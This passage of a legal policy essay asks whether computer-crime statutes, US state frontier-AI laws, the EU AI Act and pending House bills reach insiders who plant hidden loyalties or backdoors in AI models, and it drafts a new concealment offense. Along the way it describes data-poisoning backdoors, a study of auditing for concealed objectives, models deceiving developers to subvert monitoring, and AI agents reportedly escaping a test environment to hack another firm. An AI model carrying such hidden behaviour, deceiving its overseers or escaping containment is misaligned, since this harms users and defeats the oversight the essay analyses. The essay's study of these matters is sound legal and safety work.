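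In Germany, the directors' consent has the same effect as in Britain, so prosecutors would have to turn to fraud. Even when an engineer acts alone, prosecutors generally need a formal complaint from the victim to pursue data alteration or ordinary computer sabotage, unless they find a special public interest. An AI company that would rather not tell its customers about a rigged model could decline to file one.

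## Do the new frontier AI laws cover tampering by insiders?

The computer-crime laws of Britain, Germany and the United States predate large AI models. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about such models. The three state laws mention insiders who modify model weights, but they mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. None makes it an offense to plant a hidden loyalty. The EU's law comes closer to banning hidden loyalties.

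### California's published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers," meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). The act, which also contains the whistleblower protections for safety staff, places its heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

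A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." The lone engineer is plainly an internal party. "Unreleased" most naturally means unpublished, so it should cover the weights of a model that customers reach only through a website. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" the problem, and the Act sets no minimum standard. A company that let its whole post-training team edit the release version could arguably comply by saying so in its framework.

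The duty to follow the framework is more useful. If the company has promised that nobody can change a release model without a colleague's approval, and the engineer gets around that check, the company may have broken the Act, even though it is also the engineer's victim. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act has no penalty for the engineer, for any executive, or for smaller frontier developers, although some of its duties apply to those developers.

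The Act doesn't define "unauthorized," so if the chief executive secretly ordered the change, a court would probably have to decide whether hiding it from the board made the permission invalid. A company could settle the question by writing into its framework that no single person, including the chief executive, may approve a change to the weights. The secret order would then break the framework regardless of the chief executive's powers under agency law. But no company has to adopt such a rule, and executives have an obvious reason to leave it out. A company that later dropped the rule would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

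SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. A model card that falsely denied any commercial bias wouldn't break this rule, because a skewed supplier recommendation is not a catastrophic risk. A claim that nobody had bypassed the company's controls over its weights would break it if the company's leaders knew otherwise. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, which protects a company that the lone engineer has fooled.

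Two exceptions matter if federal officials want the hidden behavior. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Act might therefore not cover a dangerous loyalty that officials lawfully requested.

### New York's changes and Illinois's audits

Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the text, which copies much of California's law, including the clause about internal parties. New York's version is slightly stricter because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, and repeat violations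 can bring a $3 million penalty.

New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement, in which a privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This could help someone looking for a possible principal behind a model, but it wouldn't expose the chief executive in the running example, whose undisclosed shares are in the favored firm rather than the developer. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. A company could use that right to blame a disloyal engineer, but the Act doesn't let the state fine the engineer.

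Illinois became the third state to adopt this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, phases in its duties from 2027 and requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

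A May 2026 draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), shows what legislators were considering, though they changed the bill again before passing it. Under the draft, auditors would see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. They would assess the company's internal controls in detail, and the company couldn't make their pay depend on the result.

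Such an audit might well catch the lone engineer, or at least reveal that people could change the release model without approval. It is less likely to find the loyalty itself, because the draft requires the auditor to check whether the company complies with the law, not to search the model for hidden behavior. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

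### Europe's duty to secure the model

The EU's AI Act covers more models. According to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026), the Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Under *Article 55*, companies whose models exceed that threshold must test them, reduce "systemic risk," report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models. The cybersecurity duty goes further than SB 53, because a company that honestly described its poor security would still be in breach.

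Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. It includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm is linked to the model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. A covert political loyalty in a model that millions of people use could plausibly qualify even if it never injured anyone, though the supplier preference probably wouldn't.

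Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way. The code requires signatories to plan for insider threats, including through background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. These measures would make tampering harder for a lone engineer, but they are weaker against a chief executive, who can influence how the company carries them out.

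The Act's documentation duty in Article 53 could even affect the board's policy. A developer must keep a technical description of its model, including its key design choices and what it is designed to optimize for, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If the directors left out the supplier preference, the AI Office could call the description incomplete. The company would answer that "optimize" refers to the mathematical goal used in training, not to every commercial choice. Nobody outside the company would see the omission unless the AI Office asked for the description.

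Article 5 comes closest to an outright ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply even if the company's board had approved the technique. The harm requirement is harder to meet. Business customers who each overpaid by about $200 probably would not have suffered significant harm, but retired people whom a model had steered into ruinous investments for its principal's benefit probably would have.

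Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions tampering most directly. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have defenses against data and model poisoning where appropriate. But these duties haven't taken effect yet, and a shopping assistant isn't high-risk. The article also refers to "unauthorised third parties," which describes a hacker better than an employee, although its list of poisoning attacks isn't expressly limited to outsiders.

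Fines in the EU are much larger than in America. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Violating Article 5 can bring a fine of up to 7% of revenue.

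The fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers, not to engineers who work for them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider can be a "natural or legal person," so an individual who developed and released such a model could be fined.

Some tampering falls outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The FAQ also says that businesses don't automatically take on a provider's duties when they fine-tune someone else's model. Since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a reseller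 could add one without doing enough training to become a provider.

### Reporting a backdoor that nobody has used

Suppose the lone engineer plants a backdoor, which is worse than a supplier preference. If the model reads a certain phrase while working inside a customer's computer network, it gives control of the network to whoever sent the phrase. A month after the company releases the model, a customer's security team finds the backdoor, which nobody has used, and tells the company.

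| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does the unused backdoor count? | Maximum fine for the company | Can it punish the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Probably not | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | Probably not | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois (phased in from 2027) | 72 hours | Probably not | $1 million, then $3 million in the May draft | No |
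| EU | 2 to 15 days under the code | Possibly | 3% of revenue or €15 million | No |

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as did the Illinois draft. The definition covers unauthorized modification of a model's weights, which is what the engineer did, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury." It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these has happened in the engineer's case. The laws' 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only if the incident already counts as a critical safety incident.

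The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model had lied when the company's monitoring system questioned it about the phrase, the company might have to report it. If the model had behaved normally until the phrase appeared, it is doubtful that it "used" any deceptive technique, because the engineer deceived the company and the definition covers only deception by the model. The definition also excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a company that found the backdoor through such an evaluation might have less to report than one that found it by accident.

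In the same bill, the California Legislature used a wider definition that includes modifications causing property damage, but only in the chapter on whistleblowers. That definition doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

The company would presumably retrain the model and release a clean version. If the new version is substantially modified, California requires another transparency report. That report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to explain why the company replaced the old version.

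European law is somewhat better. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, which must be reported within five days. An employee secretly installing a way into customers' networks could count as such a breach. Signatories must also update the safety report they give the AI Office if they learn something that materially undermines it, as the discovery of a backdoor would. The supplier preference would probably trigger neither duty.

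A company that is publicly traded in the United States may also have to tell investors about tampering. According to the news outlet CNA, such companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident here means an unauthorized event that jeopardizes a company's information or systems. Rigging a model without permission could count, but rigging it under a policy the board had approved wouldn't be unauthorized. According to the same explainer, a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody's data has leaked and no customer or investor has been harmed.

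### What publishing does to people with a secret

Even weak disclosure rules may deter some tampering, because anyone hiding it would have to tell more lies. Prosecutors charged Volkswagen over its lies rather than its software, and a false statement about a framework could give the authorities a similar case. If the chief executive's order broke a published rule about changing the weights, the company would have to admit the breach or falsely claim that it had complied. The people who prepare those statements might find the change, and any of them could refuse to sign. The Illinois audit should add to the deterrent by involving someone the chief executive can't dismiss without drawing attention.

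The main objection, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), is that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits partly address this problem, but only from 2028. The fines are also too small to worry a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although a public finding that it had lied about its security could drive away customers.

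These laws do much less about the board's policy. The directors approved the change, so it probably wasn't unauthorized and needn't have broken the company's framework. An auditor checking compliance with that framework could find nothing wrong. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the names of anyone it favors. The incident category for deceptive models requires deception "against the frontier developer," which has not been deceived. In California, New York and Illinois, the directors could publish every required document truthfully and still keep the preference from customers. In Europe they would at least have to consider the documentation duty and Article 5.

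Some changes wouldn't need a new statute. New York authorized the office that will run its law to consider additional reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could use that power to make developers report backdoors before anyone is hurt, though a rule about commercial loyalties would be harder to connect to the law's focus on catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions of which models and developers the Act covers, but the department's mandate doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident.

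## Could anyone prove who did it and what they intended?

A company that discovers a backdoor may not have to report it. Even if the company does report it, prosecutors must still prove that the model has the hidden behavior, that someone trained it in on purpose, that the accused was that person, and that the accused had the state of mind the offense requires. In the older sabotage cases, crashed servers and missing files left no serious doubt that something had happened, but a model with hidden behavior may work normally in front of a jury.

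### Showing that the behavior exists

The supplier preference is fairly easy to demonstrate once someone suspects it. An investigator could write 1,000 purchasing questions, each describing three suppliers, and randomly assign the firms' names to the descriptions. A model whose choices didn't depend on the names would pick the favored firm about 333 times. Chance could plausibly move that count by 30 or so, but not to 450.

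But the investigator has to know which firm to test, and nobody can try every phrase that might trigger a backdoor. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, exploiting known flaws in the automated grader that scores answers during training. They asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to look for worrying behavior and its cause. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model did not.

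Four teams is a small sample, and they knew they were taking part in a test, but the result fits with outside audits having missed concealed loyalties in small research models. A customer who suspects a hidden loyalty will therefore struggle to prove it alone. A prosecutor with a search warrant for the weights and training data would be in a position more like that of the successful teams, but would also have to work out who planted the goal and persuade a jury that the person did so intentionally.

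### Design or accident

Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how hard it is to infer intent from a model's answers. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources accusing Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" both times, according to The Decoder (2025).

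Both changes were to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions given to a model before a conversation. The May edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. xAI said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy, according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public access to the prompts, but did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin (2025).

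Somebody almost certainly intended the May change, because someone had to write the instruction. It should have been easy to trace, since it was plain text added at a known time. But outsiders couldn't check xAI's account of who made the change or whether anyone had approved it, because xAI held the records.

In July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI called this unintended and said that the model, when asked for its own view, reasoned that xAI had made it and searched for what the company or Musk thought. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt and thought the behavior was probably unintended. The *Loyalty Capture* experiments make that more believable, since their models favored a chief executive without anyone intending it. But a missing instruction doesn't rule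 out deliberate training, and a prosecutor with only Grok's answers could not have proved whether the behavior was deliberate.

To separate design from accident, investigators would have to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which could have an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Why it suggests design | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The preference first appears after one engineer's batch of training examples | Something in the batch probably caused it | Training often has side effects that nobody wanted |
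| The favored firm is obscure | Ordinary text is unlikely to have taught the model to prefer it | A purchased dataset mentioned the firm unusually often |
| The model denies having a preference | Somebody may have trained it to lie | Models often describe their own behavior wrongly |
| The engineer owns shares in the firm | The engineer had a motive | The shares are a small part of a large portfolio |

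The company could strengthen the case by retraining the model without the suspicious batch and seeing whether the preference disappeared. Training isn't exactly repeatable, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Comparing several runs with the batch to several without it would mostly solve that problem for a cheap stage of post-training, but few companies would pay to repeat pre-training. Even a clear result would show only that the examples caused the preference, and the engineer could still say the effect was unexpected.

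### Connecting the data to a person

Davis Lu, the developer whose kill switch locked out his colleagues, left prosecutors much better evidence. Engineers investigating the crashes found the malicious code running under his user ID on a server that only he could access, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*. The kill switch had his initials in its name. He had called another program "Hakai," Japanese for "destruction," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. He had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. On the day he had to return his laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command that prevented forensic software from recovering it. In October 2019, he admitted to investigators that he had created some of the code.

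Suppose the supplier preference comes from 300 examples in a set of 50,000. A contractor drafted some of them, another AI model rewrote them, the engineer chose which to keep, a colleague approved the batch and a script merged it with others. Every example recommends a real firm for a plausible reason. Even a close inspection might find nothing incriminating, since Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which an AI reviewer couldn't filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

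The engineer could also blame an AI coding agent. That defense has some basis, because Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems with their own goals among the possible attackers. Prosecutors would want the instructions the engineer gave the agent, which could be as revealing as Lu's search history.

Good records would make it easier to prove who did it and what they intended. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies log every change to their training data, record where each item came from and which model generated any synthetic text, and keep cryptographically signed copies of the model at different stages. They also want more than one person to authorize a release, and a log of who approved it and how the model was meant to behave. They propose these measures for security, but the same records would be useful in court. An investigator might be able to show that the preference was absent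 from one saved version and present in the next, that only one batch of training data was added between them, and that the engineer had labeled that batch "formatting fixes." The false label would be strong evidence of intent.

Few companies are likely to keep a complete record. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving a model's full state at every training step would create major storage bottlenecks. Approval records can also help the defense, because the engineer can say that the company accepted the examples.

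Login records identify an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. Michael Thomas used a colleague's credentials to enter ClickMotive's office during his weekend of sabotage. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who took trade secrets, to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Investigators would therefore want door records, device identifiers and network addresses to support the training logs.

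### When the suspects control the records

A company that an engineer has deceived will usually want to help investigators. But if the chief executive ordered the tampering, the main suspect may decide what the company logs and how long it keeps the files. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing training data on systems where saved files cannot be changed, which would help if the same protection covered the logs and applied to executives.

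A company can plan to keep its records from investigators, as Uber reportedly did. According to the legal magazine CCBJ, Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the ride-hailing company had developed a "kill switch" that let staff remotely lock the computers in an office. It did so after Belgian police raided its Brussels office in March 2015 and obtained a large amount of information, including about its payments system.

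American prosecutors have strong powers to get company records. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the person who keeps a company's records can't refuse to hand them over on that ground. But a company's conversations with its lawyers are usually privileged. If those lawyers interview the post-training team about a hidden preference, the company can share the notes if it was a victim, but directors who had approved the preference would probably keep them confidential.

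Destroying records can be easier to prosecute than the tampering itself. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started yet. The law also covers any "tangible object." In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that this phrase didn't cover fish that a fisherman had thrown overboard, and the plurality limited it to objects used to record or preserve information. A disk holding old versions of a model should qualify.

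Prosecutors would still have to show why the files disappeared. AI companies have an ordinary reason to delete old model versions, which take up a lot of storage space. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed documents under its retention policy as an investigation approached. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned its conviction under a related law because the jury instructions hadn't required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. In a civil lawsuit, a judge can let jurors presume that missing electronic files would have hurt the case of the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side.

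### What the accused knew

Juries often have to infer intent from what people did. Ding's lawyers said there was no evidence that he meant to benefit his start-up or China with the documents he had copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on 14 counts, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports. Jurors could at least see which documents he had taken. In a tampering case, they might have to settle a technical dispute about the model before considering intent.

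People can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps not to confirm it. If a chief executive says, "Make sure the model looks after our friends, and don't tell me how," a jury could treat that as knowledge of the hidden preference. A reviewer who approves 300 batches a week without reading them is careless, but hasn't tried to avoid learning about a particular problem. Willful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so it may not be enough for an offense such as computer damage, which requires intent to cause harm.

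Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two cases about helping someone else commit a crime. The Justice Department accused Backpage, a classified-advertising site, of facilitating prostitution. Backpage's staff had edited advertisements to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on wording. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified, and three other officers were convicted. Prosecutors also charged FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove the company knew the drugs were illegal and intended their illegal distribution. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. An engineer who runs the company's standard training script on a batch of examples from another team is closer to FedEx, while one who rewrites the examples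 to get them past a filter is closer to Backpage.

### Getting the evidence before a jury

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a judge to check that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The test with randomly assigned supplier names should pass easily because it uses simple statistics. Testimony about what a model's internal numbers mean would be easier to challenge, since the methods are new and their error rates on large commercial models are mostly unknown. The success of three teams in the Marks experiment is encouraging, but a defense lawyer would point out that three is a small number and that they all examined the same model.

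Evidence rules have a gap when nobody testifies as an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). In a tampering case, a security manager might similarly tell the jury that the company's auditing model had picked out the engineer's batch.

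A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address this problem. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a body of judges and lawyers that recommends changes to the federal rules, redrafted it after public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how an AI system reliably produced its output. Judges would consider whether the output could be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. If nobody could explain how the system worked, judges should usually find its output unreliable, unless an expert could show through validation studies that the system rarely made mistakes.

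The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, leaving it more than three years from taking effect (Bloomberg Law, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). At hearings in October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By November, officials were moving toward shelving the project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

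Rule 707 wouldn't block the most basic evidence of tampering. A prosecutor would show the jury a rigged model's recommendations to prove that the model was rigged, not that its advice was good, just as a prosecutor might bring a rigged scale to court. The model's explanation of its own behavior is different. When users asked Grok about its conduct in May 2025, it described instructions that it said it had received. Models can make up such explanations, and the committee noted that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

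The defense would want its own expert to examine the weights and training data. A judge can restrict who sees them, but a company might still abandon the case rather than let outsiders see its most valuable secret.

### How long prosecutors have

Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, generally counted from the date the crime was complete, even if nobody had discovered it. They charged Lu within that limit. His kill switch went off in September 2019, and he was charged in April 2021, according to The Hacker News.

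A backdoor could stay hidden until it is too late to charge the person who planted it. Suppose an engineer plants one in 2027 and somebody first triggers it in 2033. If no one had used the backdoor yet, prosecutors would want to argue that planting it was already computer damage. Under that theory, however, the crime was complete in 2027 and the time to charge it ran out in 2032. To charge the engineer in 2033, prosecutors would have to argue instead that the damage happened only when the trigger worked.

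Wire fraud is easier to charge late because each electronic communication that furthers the scheme is a separate offense, so a company that keeps billing customers for a rigged model keeps committing new offenses. The time limit for charging a conspiracy usually runs from the last step taken to advance it, but in *Grunewald v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors extend that limit simply because the conspirators had kept hiding what they had done. Companies suing under the CFAA have two years from the act or from discovering the damage. England has no general time limit for prosecuting crimes as serious as the Computer Misuse Act's section 3 offense.

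### People who talk

Technical evidence matters less if somebody confesses or a message describes the plan. The paid engineer has to negotiate with the favored firm and receive its money, which should leave messages and bank records. At least the engineer witnesses the executive's secret order, and prosecutors can offer the engineer a lighter sentence in return for testimony. Federal evidence rules also let jurors hear what one conspirator said to another to further the plan. At Volkswagen, investigators could still get an engineer's email calling the software cheating about a decade after it was sent, and James Liang cooperated with them. A board vote involves directors, minutes and probably lawyers, and any employee who learns of it may have legal protection for reporting it.

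The lone engineer may never tell anyone. An executive may not need to tell anyone either, if AI systems become able to do the retraining, as Davidson and colleagues expect. The best evidence would then be the executive's instructions to those systems, which the executive might be able to delete.

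## What would a law against covert tampering have to say?

Even if investigators recovered an executive's instructions for planting a hidden loyalty, prosecutors would still need a criminal law that covers that conduct. No bill in Congress appears to mention hidden loyalties or backdoors in AI models, and most people who study the problem have asked for better security and testing rather than a new crime.

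### Who has proposed what

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues examined how the CFAA applies to attacks that manipulate a model without breaking into a computer, including attacks that build secret blind spots into it. They feared that computer-crime law fit AI models poorly and would miss some crimes while also deterring security researchers.

Congress could fix part of this by adding concealed changes in a model's behavior to the CFAA's definition of damage. That would settle the hardest question in the lone engineer's case. It wouldn't affect the policy the board approved, because the offense would still cover only damage "without authorization."

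Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, voluntary federal security standards, a center for sharing threat information, and new research programs. None of these would create an offense. Davidson and colleagues also rely mainly on prevention. They want company rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and more people able to see how a company uses its most capable systems.

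*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) does propose a crime, but for companies. Slabe was responding to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He writes that people who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system isn't a legal person.

His model is Britain's offense of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could then avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. He prefers this to the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat a firm's AI systems much like its employees, partly because that proposal ignores how careful the firm was.

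Under Slabe's offense, the lone engineer's employer would have to defend its safeguards. Its defense would be strong if its software blocked unreviewed changes and weak if the whole team could edit the release version. The directors who voted for the supplier preference could hardly claim they tried to prevent it. But an unused backdoor has caused no harm, the preference might fall below the threshold, and the offense wouldn't punish the engineer.

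### Two bills in the House

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. These incidents include any unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A company that found the lone engineer's unused backdoor would therefore have to report it, which the state laws probably don't require. A modification the board had approved wouldn't be unauthorized, and the executive's secret order would raise the same doubts about authorization as it does under the CFAA.

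The bill would also forbid developers to knowingly give a false impression in the report they publish with each new model. But the ban covers only subjects the report must address, such as supported languages, intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk, and these don't include whom the model favors.

The bill does contain a criminal penalty. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and willfully violating a suspension order would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the maximum penalty at ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. An engineer who knowingly helped run a suspended model could face prison, but making the model dangerous would not itself break this law.

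The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, but preserve generally applicable laws, so a state could probably still make covert tampering a crime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially, but that differs from reporting that a company has broken the law.

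The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. Possible triggers include a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend or hiding its actions from monitoring systems, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

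The lone engineer's loyalty might qualify as an unintended goal, because the company never wanted it. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" means a risky action the developer didn't intend. A loyalty the board ordered, however, is intended, so it would probably fall outside that category.

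In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

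### The law on poisoned products

Congress has already outlawed secretly tampering with things that others have to trust. In 1982, someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules sold around Chicago, killing seven people. The following year, Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, now 18 U.S.C. § 1365. Its main offense is tampering with a consumer product, or its label or container, with reckless disregard for and extreme indifference to the danger of death or injury.

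The law doesn't cover AI models, because it defines consumer products as foods, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and household goods that people use up. But it is a useful guide for drafting, because its main offense doesn't mention permission and so can apply to people who were allowed to handle the product.

Robert Courtney, a pharmacist in Kansas City, diluted cancer drugs to increase his profits. He pleaded guilty in 2002 to charges that included product tampering, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison. Courtney owned the pharmacy, so a law that banned only tampering done without the owner's permission would not have covered him. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether his ownership mattered.

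Another subsection, which Congress added in 2002, bans inserting writing, such as hate leaflets, into products before sale, but only if the person acts "without the consent of the manufacturer, retailer, or distributor." Congress therefore made lack of consent part of the offense where the manufacturer was one of the victims, but not where the danger was to the public.

Adding AI models to the list of products would not be enough. The main offense requires a risk of death or bodily injury, which the supplier preference doesn't create. A lesser offense covers tainting a product or making its label misleading, but only if the person intends to seriously injure a business. The lone engineer wants to help the favored firm and may not care whether other businesses are harmed.

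### A draft offense

An offense aimed at covert tampering could read as follows:

1. A person commits an offense by knowingly causing an AI model to have a covered behavior and concealing it from a protected person, intending that person to rely on the model without knowing about it.
2. A behavior is covered if it advances the interests of a particular person, organization or government, or makes the model act against its users when a particular signal or condition is present. It must be important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision to rely on the model.
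3. Protected persons are the model's customers and users, the developer's board, anyone the developer relies on to test or approve the model, and any public body with a legal right to examine it.
4. Approval by one protected person, or by any officer or owner of the developer, is no defense to concealing the behavior from another.
5. Nobody conceals a behavior by keeping technical details private, if a prominent notice tells users what the model does and whom it favors.

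"Causing" would cover a person who orders the tampering, a person who runs the training, and an executive who has AI systems do the work. "Knowingly" would exclude an engineer who carelessly uses contaminated data, and a company whose model flatters its chief executive though no one planned it.

Prison terms could follow § 1365, which allows up to three years for a misleading label, 10 for endangering people, 20 for causing serious injury and life if someone dies. A backdoor that gave an outsider control of customers' computers should probably carry the 10-year maximum even without physical danger. The offense should cover attempts, so that a company could report a hidden behavior it caught before release.

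Companies need a separate penalty. The general federal maximum fine for a company convicted of a felony is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. Customers in the running example lost $60,000, and twice that is $120,000, so the maximum would probably be $500,000 unless the company gained more than $250,000. A maximum based on revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would matter more to a large developer. Slabe points out that after a conviction, a court can also order the company to withdraw a model and put it on probation that requires it to build a supervised compliance program.

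The law also needs a clause on the time limit for prosecution, since a backdoor can stay hidden for longer than the usual five years. Congress could have the limit run from the date someone discovers the behavior. Treating the crime as continuing for as long as the engineer stayed silent would be harsher and would come close to punishing people for not confessing.

### Why concealment works better than permission

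A law against unauthorized tampering would rarely cover changes that directors approved, because directors can allow almost anything on the company's own computers. Those changes could still be illegal under a law against concealment if customers didn't know about them, because the directors' knowledge doesn't count as the customers' knowledge.

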